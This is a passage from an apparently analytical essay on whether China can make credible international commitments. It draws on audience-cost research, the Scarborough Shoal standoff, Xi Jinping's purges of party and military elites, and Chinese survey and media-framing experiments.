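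This is the best evidence that people close to government pay attention to opinion inside an autocracy. But it didn't make them more accommodating. As with the public, the main effect was greater support for a military response and for standing firm against economic punishment. Experts who spoke Chinese felt warmer towards China but favoured tougher policies from the outset. They also seemed less likely than others to harden their position when China stirred up its public.

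The experts' answers don't show why they thought China had become more resolute. Some may have believed that its leaders would now suffer at home for backing down, which is what audience cost theory requires. Others may have thought that China was preparing its people for a fight, or that a government willing to publicise a crisis must care a lot about winning it. Even someone who believes that the party completely controls Chinese opinion could treat an outburst of public anger as evidence of what the party intends to do.

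Chubb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jonathan Renshon, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Joshua Kertzer that adds to this doubt. Citizens of the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea thought autocracies were much more likely than democracies to carry out threats to use force. If people judged threats by how easily voters can punish a leader, they would be expected to think the opposite. They may think instead that autocrats are more willing to fight.

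A reputation of this kind would not make a promise of restraint more believable, and could make it less so. None of Chubb's surveys included a question about whether China would keep a promise. But Chubb and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who dislike a country are more likely to overlook its attempts to signal cooperation. The foreigners most inclined to believe China's threats may therefore be the hardest to convince that it will keep a promise.

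### Scarborough Shoal and the promise inside a threat

Every threat contains a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If a country says "leave or we will attack", the other side has a reason to leave only if it expects leaving to prevent the attack. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) uses this point to explain how public anger can help an autocracy even if its leaders are in no danger at home.

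The main example is Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea that both China and the Philippines claim. Their ships began a standoff there in April 2012. About a month later, harsh official statements and editorials in state media set off many calls for war on the Chinese internet. The Philippines returned to negotiations soon afterwards, and by the end of the standoff China controlled the reef. China kept its navy conspicuously away throughout.

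Chubb argues that the anger made China's threats more vivid, so Philippine officials paid more attention to them. The officials could also see the Chinese government managing that anger, which suggested that Beijing could stop short of war if the Philippines gave way.

On this account, the government's control over its public was an advantage, whereas Weiss argues that such control weakens the signal. Both arguments can be right because they concern different commitments. A government that can't calm its public may find it hard to back down from a threat, but also hard to promise peace in return for concessions.

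The Scarborough case is therefore one of the few in which Chinese public opinion may have made a Chinese assurance more believable, by showing that China's leaders were able to hold back. But it gave them no reason to fear punishment if they took the reef and then attacked anyway.

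## Whether Chinese party elites can still punish Xi Jinping

Weeks found that other countries resist threats from personalist regimes much more often than threats from single-party ones. China is officially a single-party regime, but Xi Jinping has gathered so much power since 2012 that many specialists now call his rule personalist. If they are right, foreign governments have little reason to think his colleagues would punish him for breaking his word.

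The party's rules make it fairly easy to replace the leader, but in practice senior leaders agree on the candidates beforehand and the Central Committee approves them. A Party Congress of more than 2,000 delegates meets every five years to elect the Central Committee, which had 205 full members after the 2022 congress. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven members in 2022) and the general secretary, who is the country's top leader. It also decides who sits on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The party constitution doesn't limit how many terms a general secretary can serve, but the committee that elects one leader can presumably elect another. It can also expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. These provisions may be why Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco list China among the autocracies with a legal way to remove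 the leader.

### The decline of collective leadership

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent anyone from becoming as powerful again. Susan Shirk describes their reforms in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018). They introduced fixed terms and a retirement age, held regular meetings of party bodies and handed some of the party's powers to government agencies. The most important result was that leaders began to leave office on schedule. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi in 2012.

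As late as 2016, the political scientist Cheng Li argued in Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* that the party's internal rules were more extensive, and even more democratic, than most outsiders realised. But in March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency has little power of its own, so the change mattered mainly because it showed that Xi meant to stay. He began a third term as general secretary in 2022. *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping's rule* (Kou, 2024) treats the return to strongman rule as one of three connected trends, along with the party's growing authority and the state's tighter control over society.

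### Who controls the police and the army

Weeks's theory suggests checking who controls the security services, who controls appointments, and whether officials could keep their careers if the leader fell.

Hu Jintao never fully controlled the security services. Jiang Zemin stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission until 2004, and generals he had promoted remained powerful for years afterwards. From 2007, another member of the Standing Committee, Zhou Yongkang, oversaw the police and the courts. Officials who wanted to complain about Hu therefore had less reason to fear that the police would tell him.

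In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), the political scientist said that Xi's purges of the army and the security services had left no official able to stand up to him. Zhou Yongkang, a former head of domestic security, is serving a life sentence for corruption. Xi became head of the party and the military commission at the same time, and he chairs the National Security Commission, which the party created in late 2013. In 2018 the military commission took sole command of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that helps put down unrest.

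### Who controls appointments

Hu had to share decisions about appointments with Jiang and other retired leaders. Before the 2007 congress, the party also asked several hundred senior officials to vote in a straw poll on candidates for the Politburo. Under Xi, the party replaced these polls with private interviews, some of which he conducted himself.

The Standing Committee chosen in 2022 shows how much had changed. According to Shih, three of the six members besides Xi (Li Qiang, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang) used to be his secretaries, and the families of two others, Zhao Leji and Li Xi, have close ties to him. The sixth, Wang Huning, spent most of his career as a policy thinker and has hardly any followers.

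In *Coalitions of the Weak*, Shih distinguishes two ways for a dictator to choose colleagues. The dictator can promote loyal followers, but a follower who becomes powerful may turn on him. Or he can form a "coalition of the weak" by promoting people who are too weak to threaten him, because they are inexperienced or have something in their past that others could use against them. Shih shows that Mao replaced experienced officials with such people late in life, and was then able to dominate the country even as his health failed. The disadvantage is that weak officials will carry out bad policies without objecting.

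Shih thinks party elders did something similar in the 1980s, when they promoted technocrats with few followers, including Jiang and Hu. The elders could still influence policy after they retired, but their protégés were later unable to resist Xi. If so, Hu may have shared power mainly because he was too weak not to, and his restraint is weak evidence about whether party rules could bind a stronger leader.

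In 2022, Shih thought Xi was mostly promoting loyal followers and balancing them against each other. He expected that Xi might switch to weaker officials if his followers began to fight among themselves.

### Whether officials would survive a change of leader

Many officials under Hu owed their careers to Jiang, to other elders or to a base in a province or ministry. A new leader would have needed some of them. Xi's former secretaries would find it much harder to win a successor's trust.

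Being close to Xi has not kept people safe. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) quotes an estimate by Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore that about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members have been expelled. The expelled members had joined in 2022, ten years into Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

This could make a plot more attractive. In the earlier example, two politburo members each got 6 by doing nothing, 10 from a successful plot and −50 from prison, so neither should act unless at least 93% sure that the other would join. Suppose that doing nothing now carries a one-in-five chance of prison. Its expected value falls from 6 to −5.2, and joining a plot makes sense if the chance that the other will join is above about 75%. (The payoffs are invented, and not everyone the party expels goes to prison.) But purges also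 make officials more afraid to talk, so they may have no way to become even 75% sure.

### How to classify and score China

Weeks used Geddes's classification, which treats China as a single-party regime. In later work, she also distinguishes between leaders of the same country, describing Mao as a personalist dictator and Deng as a leader whom other elites could constrain. By her criteria, Xi now looks more like Mao than Hu did.

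Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have also tried to measure how personal a regime is. Their index combines eight yes-or-no questions into a score from 0 to 1 for each year. The questions include whether the leader personally controls the security services, whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, and whether the party's executive committee is a rubber stamp. A party-based regime can therefore score high.

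The original data end in 2010, so they cover most of Hu's time in office and none of Xi's. Most of the questions would probably count against Xi more than against Hu. One clear exception is whether the leader founded the ruling party, since Xi inherited his. According to research by Geddes and her colleagues that Perry cites, most dictators consolidate power within ten years, but those who inherit a party are much less likely to do so at its expense. Xi seems to have consolidated power at his party's expense despite inheriting it.

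### Prestige, secrets and soldiers

If Weeks is right, Chinese elites could punish their leader as recently as Hu Jintao's leadership. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), however, casts doubt on whether elites in communist regimes can reliably do this at all. Torigian studied the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and found that personal prestige and old grudges mattered more than policy or votes, neither of which decided the outcome. Contenders also used damaging secrets from each other's past. Party rules were vague enough for contenders to manipulate which body made the decision, and the army and secret police could choose whose orders to obey.

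Weeks and Torigian both discuss Nikita Khrushchev. In 1957, his opponents on the Presidium decided to remove him, but the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, refused to recognise the decision. Zhukov used military planes to bring members of the Central Committee to Moscow, where he accused Khrushchev's opponents of approving the executions of tens of thousands of people under Stalin. Khrushchev stayed in power. The Central Committee's support mattered, but the committee might never have met if Zhukov had obeyed the Presidium.

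Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, which Weeks treats as a sign that Soviet elites could hold their leader to account. Torigian thinks they were frightened and trying to save themselves. When the Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, suggested simply discussing their complaints at a meeting, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the first to speak would be the first to lose his job. Brezhnev cried when he heard that Khrushchev might have found out about the plot. The plotters had put up with Khrushchev's abuse for years, and Torigian concludes that they acted only because they thought he was about to get rid of them.

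Both accounts imply that a leader who controls the security services is fairly safe, so they lead to much the same conclusion about Xi. They differ more over leaders such as Khrushchev and Deng, whom Weeks considers constrained. If elites act only when their own careers are in danger, they may ignore a broken promise even when they are strong enough to punish the leader for it.

Hua Guofeng held China's top posts and still fell. He was premier when Mao died in 1976, and he succeeded Mao as head of the party and the army. But the generals respected Deng more because of his record in the civil war. At a military celebration in August 1977, less than a month after Deng returned to work, the whole crowd stood and applauded his portrait. Deng then used the army's newspaper and political meetings to promote an ideological dispute that made Hua look wrong. Torigian thinks that Deng exaggerated the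 dispute and that Hua was more willing than Deng to share power. Hua offered to resign in August 1980 and formally lost the leadership of the party and the military commission the following June.

Torigian's version is hard to reconcile with the usual account of the 1980s. In *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi*, Miller credits Deng with working to restore collective leadership and calls his August 1980 speech on political reform a landmark. Torigian thinks Deng used that speech to justify removing Hua. Deng also had the Standing Committee meet as little as possible, and Zhao Ziyang, who later led the party, described himself as "just a big secretary". In 1988, two members of the committee knew that Chen Yun, the most senior elder after Deng, opposed Deng's plan to free prices, but they didn't tell the other members because that would have meant openly challenging Deng.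 The plan went ahead and caused inflation.

In a 2023 review of Torigian's book, Shih agrees with much of this but argues that party rules mattered more than Torigian allows. Only a handful of people could compete for the leadership, and generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of soldiers never tried to take it. Shih thinks the party's hierarchy and the principle that the party controls the army were strong enough to stop them. These rules may determine who can challenge a leader, but they do not ensure that anyone will.

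### Whether foreign policy has ever cost a Chinese leader office

Even elites who can remove a leader may never remove one for breaking a commitment. The closest Chinese elites have come is probably their removal of Hu Yaobang in 1987.

Hu's main offence was being soft on liberal ideas, but the charges also covered foreign affairs. The elders complained that he spoke too freely to foreigners and had invited 3,000 young Japanese people to visit China without properly consulting his colleagues. His friendly relations with Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, made him look even weaker to critics who disliked Japan.

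Hu's critics thought he had been too generous to Japan. None of their charges was about breaking a promise, and they would have had no reason to complain if he had withdrawn the invitation. As with Sadat's trip to Jerusalem, the political trouble came from making a friendly gesture.

Hu's fall is also weak evidence that elites can punish the most powerful person in China, because that person was Deng, not Hu. Torigian describes how Deng removed Hu without following the party's procedures. This angered many others in the leadership, but they couldn't stop him. When Jiang became party leader two years later, he worried about taking office in the same unpopular way.

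Soviet history suggests that party elites may not punish a leader even for a foreign policy disaster. In 1927 the Chinese Nationalists, whom Moscow had supported, turned on the Chinese communists and killed thousands of them. Leon Trotsky and other opponents criticised Stalin's China policy, but Torigian found that their criticism did nothing to stop Stalin's rise. Many provincial officials thought Stalin's critics simply wanted power.

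### The removal of the generals

Under Torigian's account, senior generals are the people Xi should worry about most. He has now removed nearly all of those at the top. This is what happened to the seven members of the Central Military Commission appointed in 2022:

| Member | Outcome | Official charges |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | In office | None |
| Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September 2026 | Disloyalty, corruption, dereliction of duty and forming factions |
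| He Weidong, vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 | Serious breaches of discipline and suspected crimes involving very large sums |
| Li Shangfu, defence minister | Dismissed in 2023, expelled in 2024 and later given a suspended death sentence | Bribery and other corruption |
| Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September 2026 | The same as Zhang Youxia |
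| Miao Hua, head of political work | Suspended in 2024, expelled in October 2025 | The same as He Weidong |
| Zhang Shengmin, head of discipline | In office, vice-chairman since October 2025 | None |

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. His father was a close friend of Xi's father, and most people regarded him as Xi's closest ally in the army. He had also fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, which gave him prestige that few other Chinese officers have. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that China removed Zhang and Liu from the state's military commission on 28 August 2026. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported their expulsion from the party on 21 September, days before Xi was due to travel to the United States for talks with President Trump.

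*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted diplomats and analysts who thought the purges had probably strengthened Xi's hold on the army. One of them, James Char of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argued that this also strengthened Xi's hold on the party, since whoever controls the army controls the party. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, rejected foreign claims that power had become concentrated in Xi personally, saying the army had always been under the party's absolute leadership. The distinction matters for audience costs because an army that obeyed the party as a whole might help it remove a leader. But Xi now shares the commission with only one other active member, so it is hard to see who else could give the army orders on the party's behalf.

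The Central Committee has become smaller too. Only 162 full members and 117 alternates attended its October 2026 meeting, according to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Loo reports that this was the lowest attendance in decades. Members endorsed the expulsion of 33 people, including former Politburo member Ma Xingrui. The committee could in theory remove Xi, but it had been confirming the removal of its own members at his urging. The communique also records unanimous praise for the party's leadership "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core".

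### Strength or fear

The purges could also mean that Xi still fears rivals. He had promoted many of the people he removed, and the party accused Zhang and Liu of forming "cliques and factions". In January 2026 Xi warned against "two-faced" officials who claim to support the leadership but do as they like. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the centre but remains frustrated with local officials who only pretend to comply. Analysts also think the approaching congress has made internal security more important to him.

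Even a very secure dictator has reason to purge people who might be dangerous. Shih points out that everyone in a one-party regime is supposed to be on the same side, so a dictator can't easily tell who has the power to mount a challenge. An open conflict would show who does, but by then it might be too late. Some of the accusations against those purged may also be true. Chen thinks the number of expulsions shows how serious corruption still is.

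The purges are good evidence that Xi can remove almost anyone, but poor evidence of how much danger he was in. The most important question for a foreign government relying on his promises is who is left to punish him. If Xi was right to fear Zhang, he was in more danger before the purge than after it.

Xi might still avoid a policy that could give his remaining rivals an excuse to act. A lost war over Taiwan or a humiliating concession could give them one. It is much less clear that they could use a broken promise of restraint against him, especially if they had helped break it and China had become stronger as a result.

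### What outsiders can see

Foreigners can see enough of Chinese politics to judge roughly whether elites could punish Xi, which is all Weeks's theory requires. They can see his titles, his former secretaries on the Standing Committee and the empty seats on the military commission, and most of this suggests he is secure.

Judging anything more precise is very difficult. In mid-2025, rumours spread outside China that Zhang Youxia had taken control of the army and that Xi was losing power, but six months later Zhang was under investigation. Torigian says in a passage quoted by New Books Network's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that China specialists have a poor record of seeing into the "black box". Historians have trouble even decades later. A Chinese scholar once scolded Roderick MacFarquhar, a leading historian of the Mao era, for leaving out of his work a meeting that MacFarquhar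 said he hadn't known about.

This also limits what Xi could do to make a promise more believable. Suppose he privately told party colleagues that they should remove him if he broke an agreement. They might take him seriously, but American officials would probably never hear about the conversation, and would have little reason to believe the report if they did.

The next Party Congress will take place in the second half of 2027. Observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term, which would last until 2032, when he will be 79. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) notes that he has no obvious successor. Char does not expect the party to fill the military commission's empty seats before the congress. If the party then appoints a younger civilian as a vice-chairman, as it did with Xi in 2010, that would be a sign of preparation for a succession.

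A promise made now may well have to last beyond that succession. The next leader could start out weaker than Xi, with colleagues better able to punish broken commitments. But Torigian found that most senior officials expected to share power after Stalin and Mao died, and within about five years the Soviet Union and China each had another dominant leader.

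## Whether Chinese citizens punish broken commitments, and whether they hear of them

Even if Xi's colleagues are unlikely to punish him for breaking a promise, the Chinese public might. Snyder and Borghard doubt that citizens anywhere care much about inconsistency, as opposed to policies they dislike. In survey experiments, however, many Chinese people object when told that their government has gone back on its word. Outside a survey, they depend on news that the government controls to learn of a broken promise.

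### An American experiment repeated in China

Ordinary polls can't show how popular a leader would have been without the commitment, so in a 2007 American study Tomz gave respondents different versions of an imaginary crisis. In every version, one country invades another and the president lets it happen. The president either stays out from the beginning or threatens to stop the invader and then backs down. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so any difference in disapproval should come from the threat and the retreat.

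Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, used the same design in China as part of three surveys of 5,375 adults in total. The detailed figures here come from their 2018 preprint, which has the same sample and main findings as the published article. The first two surveys, in February and October 2014, covered 3,261 members of an online panel, who were younger, better educated and more urban than the general population.

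On average, disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the Chinese government made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out. Tomz found a 16-point difference in the United States. The Chinese difference was 14 points in October but only 5.6 in February, when the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Other respondents read that their government had gone further before backing down. This is how much disapproval rose in each case, compared with staying out:

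| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

Unlike Chinese respondents, Americans were much harsher on a president who had gone further. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gives its government some credit for showing strength, even if it achieves nothing. The dip in the middle of the Chinese column is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between the two countries in the lower rows is large.

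In the United States, the extra disapproval came mostly from people who would otherwise have approved, and approval fell by 12 points. In China, it came mostly from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Approval there fell by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the government's supporters seem to have been fairly forgiving.

Younger people were forgiving too. Backing down raised disapproval by 14 points among respondents aged 30 or over, but by only 4.9 among those under 30. Li and Chen think this may be a result of the patriotic education campaign that began around 1994, which would mean the campaign has made young people more loyal to the government without making them demand more of it.

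### Whether party members are harsher

Weeks's theory depends on regime insiders, so the Communist Party members in the sample may offer some evidence about it. Backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among members and by 11 points among everyone else. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on the idea that insiders hold Chinese leaders to account. They suggest that members are more careful because their careers depend on personal and factional ties.

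This is weak evidence either way. The comparison includes 846 party members, only 161 of whom read that the government stayed out. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the 4.7-point gap between members and non-members has a margin of error of about 10 points, so there may be no real difference. Even if there is one, we could infer little from it about the Central Committee, whose members have far more information and power than an ordinary party member who fills in online surveys.

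### A broken promise to send peacekeepers

Tomz's story is odd for China, whose government says it opposes intervention in other countries. Li and Chen therefore wrote a more realistic one for their third survey, which 2,114 people answered in May 2015. In their story, a war between two countries causes a humanitarian crisis, the United Nations decides to send peacekeepers, and China has to choose whether to take part. The mission fails in every version.

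| What the Chinese government did | Change in disapproval, in points, compared with staying out |
|---|---|
| Promised to send peacekeepers and sent them | −0.1 |
| Promised to send peacekeepers and never did | +7.3 |
| Sent peacekeepers and withdrew them midway | +10 |

The 7.3-point difference closely matches the definition of an audience cost, because China sends no peacekeepers whether or not it promised to. Respondents also had no strong view about the policy itself, since they disapproved of sending peacekeepers about as often as they disapproved of staying out. They objected to the broken promise, although Snyder and Borghard doubt that people do this. The figure for withdrawal is less clear, because some respondents may have disliked the waste of abandoning a mission halfway.

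Li and Chen asked respondents to explain their answers. Of the 256 people who gave a usable reason for disapproving of a broken commitment, 62% mentioned China's reputation or credibility. Another 19% said the failed mission would hurt China's interests, and 13% thought China had a duty to help. Among people who disapproved when China had simply stayed out, most cited duty or interests, so the concern about reputation seems to have come from the broken promise.

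People were even more principled when Li and Chen asked about commitments in general. Of 2,017 respondents, 78% said reputation is very important and a country must keep its word. Another 17% thought it depended on the situation, and 5% put national interests above everything else. One respondent remarked that the United States was still powerful after breaking its commitments. But only about a quarter of those who read about a broken commitment disapproved of the government's actions, so many people who support the principle must be willing to overlook a breach.

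This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a promise, but the promise was to act, and the government broke it by doing nothing. China gained little beyond saving the cost of the mission, and half the respondents read that the mission's failure would hurt China. People who disapproved when China didn't send peacekeepers might feel differently if it broke a promise of restraint and gained a new weapon or captured a reef.

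### Whether people say what they think

Chinese respondents may be afraid to criticise their government, even in an anonymous survey. Li and Chen think this was not a serious problem. In the first two surveys, 41% of people disapproved of what the government did in the story, which suggests that many were willing to criticise it. They also cite research that found Chinese censors tolerate criticism of leaders, but not posts that might bring people together to protest.

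If people hide their disapproval, the experiments may underestimate the audience cost. Suppose that 30% of people disapprove when the government stays out and 42% when it backs down, but a quarter of those who disapprove won't admit it. The survey would then record 22.5% and 31.5%, a difference of 9 points instead of 12. Weiss and Dafoe (2019) examined self-censorship as a possible reason for weaker effects in their experiments in China. Self-censorship might also explain why party members looked more lenient, since they have more to lose.

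Other answers may overstate how much respondents care about keeping promises. Respondents can safely tell a Chinese researcher that countries should keep their promises, because the government says so too. One respondent justified sending peacekeepers by calling China a responsible great power, which is an official slogan. The 78% figure for those who said that countries must keep their word may therefore reflect what people think they should say more than what they believe.

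Some answers are hard to interpret. In another online experiment in China, on attitudes to policy, Jennifer Pan and two colleagues found that respondents rated their trust in the central government at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and their trust in local governments at 6.7. Many Chinese people may really trust Beijing more, or they may feel safer criticising local officials.

Li and Chen's surveys are also more than a decade old. The government has tightened its control over the media since then, and people may now be more careful about what they tell a stranger. The comparison between versions of the same story is the result most likely to still hold, because caution that affects every group equally cancels out.

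### What people would do about it

A leader can ignore disapproval that nobody acts on. When Li and Chen offered a list of options to people who disapproved in the first survey, 52% said they would forward posts online, 23% would write their own, and 24% would do nothing. But when people answered in their own words in the third survey, the most common response, given by 40%, was that they would or could do nothing. Another 15% saw nothing to complain about.

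People who had disapproved of the government in the peacekeeping story were somewhat more active. Putting their answers together with the 7.3-point increase gives an idea of how much pressure a broken promise might create. Among 1,000 people who all heard about it, 73 more would disapprove. If they behaved as the disapprovers in the survey said they would:

- 26 would do nothing
- 17 would complain on social media
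- 12 would grumble to friends
- 10 would complain to the government
- 5 would decide that the state was doing fine after all
- 3 would protest

Three in a thousand would be millions of people across China, but saying in a survey that you would protest is easier than protesting. The Chinese phrase that Li and Chen translate as "protest" can also mean lodging an objection, so some of these respondents may not have meant street protests.

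Party members with a college degree were the most likely to say they would act. Half said they would, compared with 45% of other graduates, and they were especially likely to say they would complain directly to the government. Li and Chen see this as tentative evidence that leaders have reason to care, since this group most resembles the people who choose China's leaders. But the resemblance is faint, and letters to the foreign ministry don't put any leader's job at risk.

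The Chinese government seems to take public opinion into account. *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* cites several studies that found it attentive and responsive to public attitudes on both domestic and foreign policy. Li and Chen argue that it may fear online anger more than elected governments fear bad polls, because dictators who lose power can also lose their freedom or their lives. But a government that watches public opinion closely can also change it, or silence a few loud critics, before public anger becomes dangerous. Li and Chen acknowledge that their surveys can't show how leaders respond to disapproval.

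### Bluster and good excuses

Chinese leaders can avoid some of the penalty, and even gain support, by making vague threats that don't commit them to anything. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe report two experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats even when no action followed.

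This may help explain why China's warnings are so often vague. It also makes a precise public threat more informative, because the leader has given up a safer and more popular option. The same may be true of promises, since a promise to use a technology "responsibly" is hard to break in a way that citizens would notice.

Propaganda also softened the reaction in these experiments. Approval rose when people read that restraint now would bring success later, or about the injustices China had suffered from foreign powers. The second finding is surprising, since one might expect reminders of past humiliation to make people less patient.

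Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested other excuses in a 2015 survey about an imaginary conflict between China and Japan. Some people read only that China's leader had made concessions, while others also read a reason. Approval was higher when the leader:

- promised to use economic sanctions instead of force
- said that China is a peaceful nation
- pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development
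- accepted mediation by the United Nations

The exception was backing down to American military threats. This lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. If Chinese leaders worry about public opinion, American pressure may make it harder for them to compromise.

Democratic leaders can use excuses too. In a Japanese survey from December 2021, *To War or Not to War* tested ways Japan's government could explain not fighting to recover territory if China seized it. Suing China in an international court and asking the United Nations to step in worked best. Stressing the economic cost of war did not help, although a similar argument had worked in China. The more important difference is that a Japanese opposition party can attack a bad excuse on television, while a Chinese leader's excuse will probably go unchallenged.

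Later experiments by Quek and colleagues, summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page, show that these costs are flexible. Quek and John Koo found that during the trade war between China and the United States, the Chinese government could reduce the cost of backing down by presenting it as a win. This worked less well if the Americans also claimed a win, even when the Americans had backed down. In another study, Quek and Samuel Chan found that official arguments could make Chinese citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though the arguments didn't always change how citizens felt about that rival.

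Quek found that an opponent can also lower the audience costs of backing down if it offers reassurance, appeals to shared norms or makes a threat of its own. The finding about threats is hard to reconcile with the angry Chinese reaction to American threats, so the United States may be a special case.

Excuses may work less well for formal agreements. Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu studied democratic leaders who break alliance treaties and found that various ways of getting out of a public threat did not work for a treaty. The backlash was smaller, though, if keeping the promise would have been expensive. Chinese citizens might also take a signed treaty more seriously than a speech, but they would have to know what the treaty said.

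### State television and a change of policy

A government that controls television can offer an excuse for a new policy, and it can also try to persuade people that the policy is right. Pan, Shao and Xu tested this in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*, using issues on which the Chinese government had actually changed its position.

One was the South China Sea. State television took a hard line against the Philippines in 2013 and again in July 2016. By July 2017, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had sought better relations, state television was emphasising dialogue and cooperation. The researchers showed 830 people a news segment with the tough message, the friendly message or a neutral one, then asked them to rate from 1 to 3 how much they agreed that policy should put cooperation ahead of sovereignty.

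According to the appendix to Pan and colleagues' article, the average was 1.63 after the neutral segment, about 1.80 after the friendly one and 1.31 after the tough one. Viewers moved towards whichever position they had just seen, regardless of their previous views. The tough segment had nearly twice the effect of the friendly one, but this difference could be due to chance. Even after the friendly segment, the average viewer leaned towards sovereignty.

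The effects did not clearly last. When 354 people answered the questions again two days later, neither segment had a measurable effect on their views about the South China Sea. The smaller sample makes this hard to interpret, and the state repeats its messages far more often than a researcher can. One segment on the other issue, the reform of state-owned companies, still had a strong effect after two days.

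Viewers in the experiment weren't told that their government had changed its mind or broken a promise. The results show that state television can make a new policy more popular, which is not quite the same as making people forgive the reversal. But either would reduce the punishment, c, in the opening example. A government that wanted to abandon a promise of restraint would also be using the tough message, which fits what most viewers already think.

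### What newspapers report when another country accuses China

All these experiments gave people the relevant news. *Strategic Censorship?* (Chung 2025) examines what Chinese readers see by studying how 116 Chinese newspapers covered disputes at the World Trade Organization. These disputes make a good test because the accusations are public and concern commitments that China made when it joined. By the time of the study, other members had brought 45 cases against China, and China had brought 21.

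Chung expected the government to treat accusations differently depending on which country made them. Chinese readers may suspect that an accusation of breaking trade rules is true if it comes from a friendly or neutral country, but they are more likely to see one from the United States as a hostile attack. The government therefore has less to fear from news of a U.S. accusation and can even use it to show that foreigners treat China unfairly.

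Chung searched newspapers from 2002 to 2020 for articles that appeared within a week of an official step in a dispute. Taking every combination of a newspaper and a dispute it could have covered, this is how often the paper did so:

| Other party to the dispute | China made the complaint | The other party accused China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33% | 39% |
| Any other member | 43% | 28% |

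Newspapers covered American accusations against China more than China's complaints against the United States, but they covered accusations from anyone else much less than China's complaints against them. American disputes were probably not simply bigger news, because in these figures newspapers covered fewer of China's complaints against the United States than of its complaints against others.

The pattern was stronger when Chung controlled for the industry, the type of dispute, the year and the number of countries involved. In newspapers that party committees control directly, accusations against China by countries other than the United States were 44 percentage points less likely to appear than Chinese complaints against those countries. The gap was 40 points in more commercial newspapers. In disputes with the United States, neither group of newspapers was clearly more likely to report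 one side's complaints than the other's.

Chung argues that the government is at least partly responsible, because the contrast between American and other disputes was sharper in party-controlled papers and did not appear in American newspapers. But the two groups of Chinese papers look fairly similar, so editors' own judgement or fear of trouble may explain much of the pattern. The evidence of direct orders is better for the trade war. In 2018, leaked instructions told Chinese outlets how to cover it, and it was the most censored subject on the social media platform WeChat.

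Chung also surveyed 1,656 Chinese adults to see how they reacted to such news. People who read that the United States was suing China became more negative about free trade and international institutions than people who read that China was suing the United States. When the other party was the European Union, the difference was smaller and less certain. Mentioning a lawsuit reduced support for international law regardless of who had brought it.

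So the accusations Chinese readers are most likely to see are also the most likely to turn them against the rules. Chung's survey measured views of the rules, so it doesn't show whether American accusations make the government more or less popular. But someone who sees a rule as a foreign weapon has little reason to punish a leader for breaking it.

### Publicising a defeat

The Chinese government sometimes publicizes accusations that it has broken a commitment. On 12 July 2016, an international tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. The tribunal ruled under a treaty that China had ratified and that makes such decisions binding. China had refused to take part and said it would ignore the result. This was arguably an open breach of an international commitment, but state television announced the same day that the ruling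 was legally invalid, as part of a large publicity campaign.

Andrew Chubb and Frances Yaping Wang have examined why an authoritarian government would draw attention to an embarrassing defeat. It might want to mobilise its people, threaten other countries, distract from problems at home or calm the public. They argue that a single campaign can serve several of these purposes.

The Chinese government also had a reason to explain itself. Two years earlier, The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) had described a survey in which 61% of Chinese respondents supported taking maritime disputes to the United Nations for arbitration, while 41% would accept sending troops over the Senkaku Islands. Many people might therefore have thought an international ruling was reasonable if they had first heard about it from a source other than the government. By attacking the tribunal immediately,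 the government could present its refusal to comply as a defence of China's rights.

### Hearing about a breach and believing it

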